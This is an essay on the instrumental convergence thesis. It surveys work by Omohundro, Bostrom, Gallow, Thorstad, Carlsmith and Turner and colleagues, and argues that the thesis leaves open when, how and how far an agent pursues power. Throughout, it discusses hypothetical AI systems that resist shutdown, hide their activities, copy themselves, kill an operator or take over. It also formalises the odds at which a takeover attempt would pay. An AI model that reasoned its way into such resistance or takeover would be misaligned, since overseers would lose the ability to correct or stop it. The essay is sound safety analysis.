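# What instrumental convergence leaves unpredicted: when an agent acts, by what means, and how far it goes

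## The instrumental convergence thesis and the four questions it leaves open

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different ultimate aims will tend to want many of the same things along the way. For example, a chess program and a program that designs medicines would both do better if they kept running and had more computing power. People may build a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system without knowing what goals it has ended up with, but if some aims serve nearly every goal, they can still predict something about that system. The usual examples of such aims are survival and resources, and an AI system could come into conflict with people over both. This idea therefore comes early in many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous.

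The instrumental convergence thesis supports only limited predictions. Someone who knows that an agent has a reason to gain resources does not know when it will try, what method it will use, how much it will take or what it will sacrifice to get them.

### Goals, expected utility and ignorance about the agent

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. Buying an airline ticket is an example given in *Instrumental convergence*, an entry from about 2016 in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals people want them to have). Travellers buy tickets because they want to be somewhere else, so there is no need to suppose they have a separate urge to buy tickets. A convergent instrumental goal, or convergent subgoal, is an instrumental goal that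 serves a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

An "agent" here is any system that chooses its actions based on what it expects them to bring about. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for this pattern of choice and implies nothing about feelings.

The usual model of the choice is expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and scores an act by weighting the utility of every outcome by its probability and adding up:

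$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

It then takes the act with the highest score. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied this to a harmless-sounding robot that cares only about playing chess. Suppose its utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 1,000 more if nobody switches it off and none if somebody does. Staying where it is leaves a 10% chance that a technician switches it off, which gives an expected utility of 900. Rolling out of reach cuts the chance to 1% without losing it any games, which gives 990. So the robot rolls away, even though its utility function doesn't include survival. The ranking would be the same if its utility were the number of games of draughts it wins.

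Omohundro defends this model with an argument from economics that an agent that departs from it leaves itself open to loss. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off by their own standards. The philosopher Christian Tarsney also uses expected utility in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but he regards it as a substantive assumption and doubts that arguments from sure losses show that every well-optimised agent must fit the model.

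The other assumption is that the agent's final goals are unknown. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) supports this assumption with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If he is right, we cannot infer a system's final goals from how intelligent it is. Bostrom sees at least three ways to predict what a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) would be motivated to do. We could base the prediction on the goal its designers succeeded in giving it, on the human mind it was copied from, or on instrumental goals that would be useful for nearly any final goal. Only the last method works when we know almost nothing about the agent's goals.

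Philosophers make this thesis precise by treating the unknown goals as a random draw. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, puts a probability distribution over all the desires she might have, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. Tarsney similarly uses a random utility function, and he requires that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leave the probability unchanged, so that the model favours no outcome in advance. Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument, but he grants as a fair objection that if developers train Sia for a task, she is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things she might desire. This objection seems to deserve more than a passing concession, because a result about all possible goals applies to real systems only to the extent that training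 picks goals at random.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The modern discussion starts with *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his account, goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own workings and improve themselves. They will make their goals explicit as utility functions and protect those functions from modification. They will also tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

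An agent can have a tendency without acting on it, so the 2008 wording is fairly cautious. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, went further, describing the drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. In a more dramatic version of his chess robot example, the robot breaks into computers and robs banks to get more computing power and money, and it kills the roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. But the killing depends on two extra facts that Omohundro states: the robot believes that the roboticist will persist, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

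Bostrom gave the idea its current name and its most quoted form. He wrote that attaining several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This argument infers what agents will do from what would be useful for them to have, and that inference is open to dispute.

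He also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but we don't say they have a drive to do so.

Bostrom discusses five convergent values, and he attaches exceptions to all of them.

| Convergent value | Why it helps with most final goals | An exception Bostrom allows |
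|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy |
| Goal preservation | A later self with the same goals will go on serving them | An agent may change its goals so that partners will trust it to keep a bargain |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own |
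| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values | The cost of obtaining and learning a technology may exceed its benefit |
| Resources | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project | An agent without cheap ways to expand, or one that arrives after its rivals, may find expansion not worth the cost |

He gives a biological example of an exception for cognitive enhancement. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. It still pursues its ends, but intelligence is less useful to it now that it no longer has to move. The other exceptions work similarly. Whether one of them applies depends on prices, rivals, partners or the agent's physical make-up, none of which appears in the statement of the thesis.

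### A direction of preference, with no date, method or quantity

The thesis is qualitative. In the chess robot example, it is the claim that 990 is greater than 900, and that the corresponding comparison has the same result for most other goals. It does not specify how large the difference is, and would be equally true if the figures were 901 and 900.

Arbital's entry contains a semi-formal version of the thesis that makes its limits easy to see. It divides the strategies open to an agent into two classes, X and everything else, and considers the best strategy for each of a large number of simple utility functions (the entry suggests short computer programs, between 20 and 1,000 bits long). X is instrumentally convergent if at least 90% of these best strategies fall in it. The entry describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary, and nobody has run the calculation, so the test is a way of stating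 a judgment.

The test can only place an agent's best strategy within a class. If the class is "acquire more resources", it includes both a plan to buy a warehouse next week and a plan to seize a continent in forty years. A narrower class would describe the agent's behaviour in more detail, but we could be less confident that the behaviour is convergent, because the best strategy is more likely to fall outside the class. Arbital's example is "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes", which is far more specific than "acquire resources" and far less likely to be optimal for most goals.

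A partial reply is that if people can think of a strategy that would produce a huge number of paperclips, an agent that wants paperclips and is better than people at getting them should produce at least that many, whatever strategy it uses. Arbital puts the figure at 10^55 for an initially unopposed superintelligence. This prediction is quantitative, but making it requires knowing the final goal and assuming that nobody opposes the agent, and the thesis was supposed to be useful to people who know the agent's goals poorly or not at all. The entry also warns that claims of convergence describe the space of possible agents and do not forecast what any laboratory will build.

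Bostrom himself wrote, shortly before the conclusion of his paper, that the existence of convergent reasons "does not imply that the agent's behavior is easily predictable", even when the reasons apply to the agent and the agent recognises them. He argued that a superintelligence might find plans that would never occur to a human, perhaps by exploiting undiscovered physics. He thought one could predict that the agent would pursue the convergent values and use them for its final goals, but not which specific actions it would take.

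The caveat is mostly about methods, and it would disappear if people were clever enough to foresee every plan. But an observer who could list every plan open to the agent would still need to know something about its goals, its beliefs about success and failure, and its patience to tell which plan it prefers. This information would be missing even if the agent were no cleverer than the observer.

Some forecasts are more detailed. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. It then predicts that a superintelligence would hide its activities until humans could no longer interfere, place copies of itself where nobody would look, and prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century. These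 predictions don't follow from the need for resources alone. They also depend on premises about the situation, chiefly that people might shut the system down and might build a competitor, and on the premise that the system has some open-ended preferences that no amount of resources satisfies. A reader can therefore accept the instrumental convergence thesis but reject the forecast because they reject these premises.

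### Timing, means, magnitude and trade-offs

Suppose we know only that a woman named Anna wants more money. This is a safe guess about most people because money helps with many plans, which is also why resources are a convergent goal. Knowing this leaves four questions open, and the answer to each can vary while the others stay fixed.

Timing is the question of when an agent acts on a convergent goal, and under what conditions it acts now rather than waiting. Anna might look for the same better-paid job this month or in five years, when her children have left home. Bostrom gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. The system cooperates with people while that yields the most digits, and stops as soon as it expects to get more by destroying them. The example gives the condition for the change, but when that condition will be met, if ever, depends on the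 system and its surroundings.

Anna might also work for the money, borrow it or steal it, and the sum and the date could be the same in every case. The question of means is which of the available methods an agent chooses. Omohundro writes in his 2013 text that systems will be motivated to take what others have by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". An agent that only trades and one that murders both fit that description. For the people who own the resources, whether a system trades for them or uses one of the other methods matters more than whether it wants them.

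She may need only enough money to repair her car, or she may never regard any sum as sufficient. Magnitude is the question of how far an agent goes in pursuit of a convergent goal and where, if anywhere, it stops. Bostrom thinks that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead an unopposed superintelligence to expand without limit, because self-copying probes would let it acquire each further star system with very little extra effort. He also thinks that agents without such technology may often find further resources not worth any effort. The same goal could therefore lead to either outcome, depending on how much effort it takes to acquire more resources.

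Finally, Anna may have to choose between the money and her health, or between the money and her evenings, and all three help her with nearly everything else she wants to do. A trade-off between convergent subgoals arises when an act that serves one of them damages another. The question is which one the agent will favor, and how much of one it will give up for a given gain in the other. Omohundro describes a few such cases. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products, and a system facing defeat in war would rather have its goals partly changed than be destroyed. The standard lists include both goal preservation and survival but don't rank them.

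Although the four questions are distinct, an answer to one often bears on another. The means can affect the timing, since a burglar has to wait until the house is empty and a job applicant does not. The amount someone needs can also affect the means they choose. A person who needs only the bus fare home has little reason to plan a robbery.

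## From "useful to have" to "will be pursued"

Anna might also do nothing. Plenty of people would like more money but never look for a better-paid job, because looking takes effort and they like the job they have. Likewise, an agent that could use more resources may not pursue them, and whether it does depends on more than their usefulness.

### Two claims in one sentence

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis begins with a claim about what would help agents achieve their goals. From this he infers a second claim, introduced by the words "implying that", about what many agents are likely to pursue.

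Gallow thinks this is a bad inference. The first half, which he calls the convergent instrumental value thesis, is that it would probably be valuable for Sia, his imaginary superintelligence, to have power, technology, resources and so on. He reserves the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the second half, that it would probably be rational for her to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take to get, and he might fail anyway. Any argument that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous needs the second claim, because it has to predict what Sia will do.

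In another of his cases, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She has no competing interests and no scruples, but it would still be irrational for her to improve her own mind or stockpile resources first, because that would delay the milk. Gallow doesn't treat this case as a refutation, because the thesis concerns what is likely across many possible goals. He tests that claim about likelihood separately with a formal model.

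He also warns against making the first claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and with no downside, then power is useful to have, but so are birthday candles with no downside, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect those. He thinks people often hide the same gap by saying that an agent "will be incentivised" to achieve something. This can mean that the agent would benefit from achieving it, which is easy to show, or that it would be rational for the agent to try, which is much harder to show. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems' incentives to weaken human override, separates the two meanings. It describes a capable agent as preferring a world where people have less power to override it, other things being equal. That preference guides action only where the benefits of some available response outweigh its drawbacks.

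Even the first claim can be harder to establish than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a state may occur more often in successful courses of action than in unsuccessful ones without causing the success. For example, thriving companies tend to have large offices, but renting one wouldn't save a struggling company.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's sentence in the same place. He calls the claim about what would help agents Goal Realization, and the claim about what they are likely to pursue Goal Pursuit. He adds a third, much stronger claim about the degree of pursuit, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He finds that many later authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

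Thorstad doubts the step for a different reason than Gallow does. Goal Realization is about individual goals, whereas Goal Pursuit is about agents, who usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

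One objection is that an AI system might have none of these human scruples. Thorstad points to language models as evidence that it might have some. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it has a task and the means to carry it out. Still, the refusal makes it less safe to assume that an AI system will have only the aim in its instructions.

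### What has to be true before an agent attempts a takeover

Gallow and Thorstad show that "useful to have" does not by itself imply "will be pursued". In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) tries to list what else is needed. He focuses on takeover, in which an AI system, or several together, gains control over humanity against its will, but he intends the list to cover smaller steps too, such as interfering with a shutdown.

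Some of his conditions concern the system's ability to act as an agent. It must be able to search over plans and choose between them, and planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model, for example, might be able to produce an effective plan even if it doesn't choose its words based on predictions of their effects. The system must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, which people who resolve to go to the gym every day often fail to do.

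Finally, the agent has to consider a takeover plan. Someone who goes to fetch coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts this with a sociopath who feels no guilt and would gladly rob an elderly neighbour, but has never thought of it. An AI system like the sociopath is safe only as long as it overlooks a plan it would judge worth pursuing.

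Two more conditions concern the system's goals. The system has to care at least partly about causing outcomes in the world, and it has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and then be useful. For example, if a system's goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes, a takeover that would take longer than that doesn't help.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because an assistant that could run a company or finish a week-long coding project would meet them. He is less confident about the time horizon. The classic arguments often assume an AI that cares about the entire future, but training a system to make money over the next year gives it a reason to look only about a year ahead.

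An agent that meets all the conditions will attempt a takeover only if it prefers its favourite takeover plan to what Carlsmith calls its best benign alternative, the plan it likes best among those that involve no takeover. He thinks five factors affect this choice. The first is how satisfied the agent is with the best benign alternative. The second is ambition, which is how much it values the situation after a successful takeover, leaving aside what it did to get there. The third is inhibition, which is its aversion to the acts that the plan requires. Someone may want the money in a bank, for example, but refuse to steal it. The last two are the agent's own estimate of its probability of success and its aversion to the outcome of a failed attempt.

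### The five factors as a decision rule

Carlsmith presents these factors in a diagram and gives no formula. The following rule is therefore not his own, but a simple formalisation of his factors as a comparison of expected utilities. The agent attempts a takeover if

$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > B$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $A$ is ambition, $I$ is inhibition, $F$ is aversion to failure and $B$ is the value of the best benign alternative, all but $p$ on the same utility scale. If success is better for the agent than failure, solving for $p$ gives the probability of success that it needs:

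$$p > \frac{B + F}{A - I + F}$$

The denominator is how much better success is than failure, and the numerator is how much better the best benign alternative is than failure. An agent therefore needs a high chance of success if the benign alternative already provides most of the gain from failure to success.

The table applies the rule to four agents. The numbers are invented, and the value of successful takeover is 100 for every agent.

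| Agent | Inhibition $I$ | Aversion to failure $F$ | Best benign alternative $B$ | Attempts if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 20 | 50 | 10 | 0.46 |
| Fairly content | 20 | 50 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Nothing to gain from good behaviour | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| No inhibition, no fear of failure | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |

Power would be equally useful to all four agents, and the instrumental convergence thesis is equally true of them. At a 50% chance of success, the fairly content agent would leave power alone and the other three would try to take it. At a 20% chance, only the last of the four would try. Someone who knew only how useful power would be to each agent couldn't predict which of them would try to take it.

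The rule also shows how the earlier examples differ. Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with the robbery, so $p$ is 1 and the decision depends only on his inhibition. For Gallow, the likely cost and the chance of failure both count against trying to become a billionaire. In the milk case, success is worth less than the benign alternative because the milk arrives late. The required probability is above 1, so no chance of success would be high enough.

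The thresholds also depend somewhat on whether the inhibition applies when a takeover fails. Carlsmith's 2024 definition counts it only when the takeover succeeds, but an agent that has to lie to people at the start will have lied even if the plan fails. If the 20 points of inhibition apply to failed attempts as well, the first threshold rises from 0.46 to 0.53 and the second from 0.69 to 0.73.

Commenters on Carlsmith's essay disagree about how large $B$ would be for a misaligned system. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI could gain wealth lawfully, which would make the benign alternative more attractive. Another commenter guesses that the best benign alternative would be worth almost nothing to such a system, because its values would hardly overlap with ours.

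The third row of the table shows that an agent in that position would still need a 38% chance, because a failed attempt would leave it worse off than not trying. This deterrent also disappears if the agent expects people to switch it off however well it behaves, and the punishment for a failed takeover is the same. If we set the value of being switched off at 0, $B$ and $F$ are both 0, and any chance of success is worth taking. Punishing failure therefore deters an agent only if it expects good behaviour to lead to something better than the punishment.

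### Does a very capable agent face any costs?

A natural objection is that these calculations apply to people and weak AI systems, but not to a superintelligence. Gallow reports hearing in conversation that a superintelligence could acquire resources, technology and cognitive improvements much more easily than a human could, so it would be more willing to pursue them. On this view, it would be like the agent in the last row of the table, or even less constrained.

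Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so saying that Sia's costs are low is a claim about her desires. People who accept the orthogonality thesis have no basis for that claim, because they hold that we can't infer an agent's desires from its intelligence. Suppose Sia most wants to calculate digits of pi and is deciding whether to carry on or take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow says we shouldn't dismiss the possibility that she would rather not take the break.

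His answer seems right about inhibitions but less convincing about effort. A more capable agent can build a factory with less time and energy, but its time is also more valuable, because it could get more of what it wants by doing something else. Whether the factory is worth building depends on how it compares with those other uses of time, and greater intelligence improves both. A short delay to gather resources would usually still be worthwhile for an agent whose goal extends over a very long future, but not for one that has to deliver milk.

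In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues that even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit, in order to check repeatedly that it had made them correctly. He says this could happen "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", and only so long as no alternative had a higher expected utility. In another footnote, he allows that even a superintelligence without rivals might choose not to develop a technology, for example because one of its final values forbids it.

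Carlsmith argues that the low-cost reply depends on an assumption about how powerful AI systems will be. He reconstructs what he calls the classic argument for AI risk, which he finds in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and much of Yudkowsky's writing, and concludes that it relies heavily on some AI systems being so powerful that they could take over easily, in many different ways, and with almost certain success.

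This assumption removes terms from the rule. If success is almost certain, $p$ is close to 1 and aversion to failure hardly matters. If there are many routes to success, the agent can look for one that involves nothing it objects to, so inhibition falls towards 0. For instance, an AI with a firm rule against killing people might have no rule against designing another system that will kill them. Only the comparison between $A$ and $B$ remains, so the agent will pursue takeover if it would help with its goals even slightly. In this special case, "useful to have" comes close to implying "will be pursued".

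Even then, Carlsmith points out, the agent also has to value the kind of takeover that is actually available. Someone might be glad to receive a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no use for one they could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. The agent may also have other motives. He imagines a person who wants to make a single paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would make them slightly surer of the paperclip but would require a month of hacking and construction away from home, so they stay home.

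A small chance of failure can make takeover a bad choice even for an agent that cares only about one paperclip. Carlsmith says that if the attempt carried at least a 1% chance of getting the agent shut down and the paperclip destroyed, takeover would look less appealing as a way to check that the paperclip exists. Suppose the agent is already 99.99% sure that it has made the paperclip. A successful takeover would raise its confidence by at most 0.01 percentage points, while the attempt would bring a 1% risk of losing the paperclip. The risk is a hundred times larger than the gain, so the agent should do nothing.

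Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) shows how much can depend on this assumption. It considers an AI that earns a fixed reward at every step and that people may permanently shut down at any step. The AI can cooperate and accept this risk, or take control, which ends the risk for good but brings a one-off loss of reward. In the main example, the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99 (the discount factor). Cooperation is then worth about 50 steps' reward and taking control is worth 99 minus the loss, so the AI takes control if the loss is below about 49 steps' reward. Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans by default.

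However, the model assumes that every attempt succeeds, which Saklakov says keeps the analysis simple. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, trying would be worthwhile only with a better than 51% chance of success, even if the attempt sacrificed no reward. If it sacrificed 20 steps' reward, the AI would need about a 71% chance. The incentive to escape shutdown is the same in all these versions, but his conclusion holds only for an AI that is likely enough to succeed.

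Tarsney, using a different formal framework, also finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Carlsmith accepts that the situation would be extremely scary if AI systems could take over as easily as the classic argument supposes. But he thinks earlier and weaker systems also matter greatly, partly because people might use their work to make later ones safer, and the full calculation applies to those weaker systems.

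### How Carlsmith revised the framework

Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, keeps the basic comparison but applies it to all "rogue" behaviour, meaning attempts to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. The best benign alternative becomes the "best non-rogue option". His larger change is to separate an agent's options from its attitudes to them. A rogue option has some likelihood of success. Success has a "path", which is what the agent must do to get the power, and a "pay-out", which is the power itself and the circumstances in which the agent would have to use it. Satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and aversion to failure are the agent's attitudes to different parts of these options.

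His example is an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She believes she has about a 50% chance of getting away with roughly $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then leave her normal life and live abroad under another identity. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million in that life abroad, which may be much less than she would want it at home. With the first two sets of numbers in the table, she would steal the money if she disliked her job and stay honest if she were fairly content with it.

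The separation suggests two ways to prevent the theft. The company could make its payment system harder to hack, or it could hire people who object to stealing. Carlsmith calls the corresponding approaches to AI "option control" and "motivation control", and thinks safety will probably depend on a combination of them, as crime prevention does. Neither has to be perfect if together they make not going rogue the AI's better choice.

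Carlsmith also separates two ideas that the 2024 essay had mostly treated together. Power-seeking is "easy" if an attempt is very likely to succeed, and "many-path" if there are many ways to do it. He expects the two to go together often, but they remove different obstacles. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success by a single route, but its inhibition about that route is 95. If the other values are those of the dissatisfied agent in the table, the attempt is worth about 4.5 and the benign alternative is worth 10, so the agent doesn't try. Carlsmith suggests that if developers have good control over an AI's inhibitions, they might be able to block most routes to takeover by giving it aversions to lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else its overseers would object to on the spot.

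In the essay, Carlsmith writes that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, and that his 2021 report on power-seeking AI somewhat neglected these details. He now expects AI agents to meet, or nearly meet, the conditions on agency and motivation by default. He thinks it is much less clear that their incentives will favour going rogue, even if they are superintelligent.

He doesn't claim that the framework covers every motive. The employee might be put off by the work and stress of the theft, which are drawbacks of the path but not inhibitions in the usual sense. The framework also works best if her attitudes to the different parts of the picture are fairly independent, and they may not be. She might refuse to steal because it would be greedy to choose theft when she already has a comfortable salary. That objection comes from comparing the two options, so it doesn't belong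 neatly to either one.

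## What the power-seeking theorems prove

To apply Carlsmith's framework, we need to know how ambitious, inhibited and contented an agent is. Some theorists have tried to predict behaviour without this information. They describe an environment, consider all the goals an agent could have in it, and prove which choices would be best for most of those goals. Most of this work builds on the model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper proves that in many environments the best choice for most goals keeps options open, and that this usually means avoiding shutdown.

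### Measuring power in a small environment

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe step-by-step decisions. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns every state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there. As in Saklakov's model, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor, written $\gamma$ here. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

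The main example has eight states. From a starting state, the agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down permanently, and it can never come back. Each room has an entrance, an upper corner and a lower corner. In the right room, the agent can stay in either corner indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower corner, but from the upper corner it has to move to the lower one on the next step.

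Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$, because the agent can no longer affect it. It then averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns the discounted total into an amount per step.

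Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. In the right room, it can settle in whichever corner has the higher reward, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3. The average for the left room is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$, because an agent that prefers the upper corner can be there only every other step. The right room therefore gives the agent the most POWER and shutdown the least.

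### What "most reward functions" means

That ranking depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the agent were certain to be rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold across permutations of a reward function, which keep the same values but assign them to different states.

They compare this to a vote. Each permutation votes for whichever of two actions is optimal under it. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if it never loses such a vote, whatever reward function we start with. (The full definition covers probability distributions over reward functions, and a single known reward function is a special case.)

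There are 28 reward functions that give 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the rest. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going right is the only best choice for 10 of them, going left for 8 and shutting down for 7. Left and right tie for best in the remaining 3. Going right is therefore the only best choice more often than going left, but still for only just over a third of the reward functions.

The proof that right is better than left under at least as many reward functions as the reverse relies on swapping the rooms' rewards. If left is better under some reward function, exchanging the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes right better, because the agent can now do on the right everything it could previously do on the left, for the same rewards at the same times. Each reward function that makes left better therefore has its own counterpart that makes right better. The right room also lets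 the agent stay in its upper corner, which makes right better under some additional reward functions. The general theorem applies when the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, identical except for the names of the states.

Exact copies are rare in larger environments. Turner and colleagues prove a second result, under weaker conditions, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward ($\gamma = 1$). Only the states or cycles of states where these agents can end up matter to that average. Optimal policies therefore tend not to end up in any given permanent state if others are available. Designers often represent shutdown as a single permanent state, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

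In Pac-Man, for instance, a player next to a ghost can either die at once or move away and still reach thousands of different outcomes. Moving away is optimal for most reward functions, although most of those functions look nothing like the game's scoring system.

| Choice | POWER after entering, at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Only best choice, out of 28 permutations | Chance of being best with random rewards, for an extremely patient agent |
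|---|---|---|---|
| Right room | 0.67 | 10 | 47% |
| Left room | 0.59 | 8 | 29% |
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 7 | 24% |

The last column uses the same independent random rewards as the POWER figures. Avoiding shutdown is best for about 76% of random reward functions, but no single choice is best for more than half of them. "Most" always refers to a comparison between two options, and Turner and colleagues note that two such comparisons may hold for different sets of permutations.

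### No margin, cost, date or method

The vote counts how many reward functions favour an action, but doesn't measure how strongly they favour it. An agent that would get a reward of 1.001 on the right and 1 on the left counts the same as one that would get 1,000 on the right and 1 on the left. Carlsmith's comparison depends on the size of that difference, since an agent that gains almost nothing from power will give it up to avoid a slight risk or an act it slightly dislikes.

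POWER does take account of amounts, because it is an average, but the two measures can disagree. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. With random rewards, the route to less POWER is optimal two-thirds of the time, so seeking POWER there is not optimal for most goals.

In the small environment, the agent also needs no more steps to go right than to go left. If the right room were a few steps further away, its rewards would arrive later, so it would no longer contain an exact copy of the left room's options and the theorem for ordinary discount factors would not apply. Suppose the best an agent can get is 1 per step on the left and 1.1 per step on the right, and it earns nothing on the way. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it would accept up to nine extra steps to reach the right room, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ it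 wouldn't accept even one. The result for $\gamma = 1$ still applies, but only because such an agent ignores any temporary loss of reward, however large.

A step in the model could last a millisecond or a year, so the theorem doesn't predict the date when an agent would seek power. Turner and colleagues explicitly make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. The model also starts the agent at the fork and leaves out how long a real system might take to reach one.

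The theorem also doesn't identify which method an agent would use when several would preserve the same options. A real system might avoid shutdown by persuading its operators that it is useful, by copying itself to another computer or by disabling the switch. If these methods led to equally large and similar sets of outcomes, the theorem would give no reason to expect one over another.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, extrapolating from their results, that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Their model contains only one agent, so there is no other agent to take resources from, and they write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER would disempower others. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

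### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also treats the desires of his agent, Sia, as random, but he lets her care about any difference between outcomes, including which act she performed to get there. He thinks this is closer to the decisions real agents face. Under his assumptions, when Sia has only two acts to choose from and no further choices follow, her desires are equally likely to favour either act. But he finds three biases in more complicated decisions.

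One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act has only one possible outcome, its expected utility is a single random number. If it has many possible outcomes, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers, which will usually be close to the middle. The act with one possible outcome is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with 33% each without the bias. He also proves that each act always has at least a 25% chance when there are three acts, and at least a 12.5% chance when there are four.

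He doesn't think this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list. Sia may find it hard to predict what she would do after improving her own mind, so self-improvement could leave more to chance. The result of trying to wipe out humanity would depend on how people responded, which is also hard to predict.

Another bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will choose the first prize. Changing them gives her one particular outcome, while keeping them gives her the better of two others. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them, and that the chance is exactly two-thirds if the values of the three outcomes have the same distribution. He regards desire preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though he doesn't claim that every decision has this bias.

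The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines that Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With ten equally promising prizes, she has a 10% chance of liking the first one best, so she has a 90% chance of waiting. The effect can be large, and it grows with the number of prizes.

But it doesn't amount to a desire to survive. In another of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With random desires, she is much more likely to play if she can commit to a plan, because many more plans begin with playing. This fits with Turner and colleagues' result. The safe option is a single permanent outcome, and optimal policies tend to avoid any particular permanent outcome, whether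 or not the agent is alive in it.

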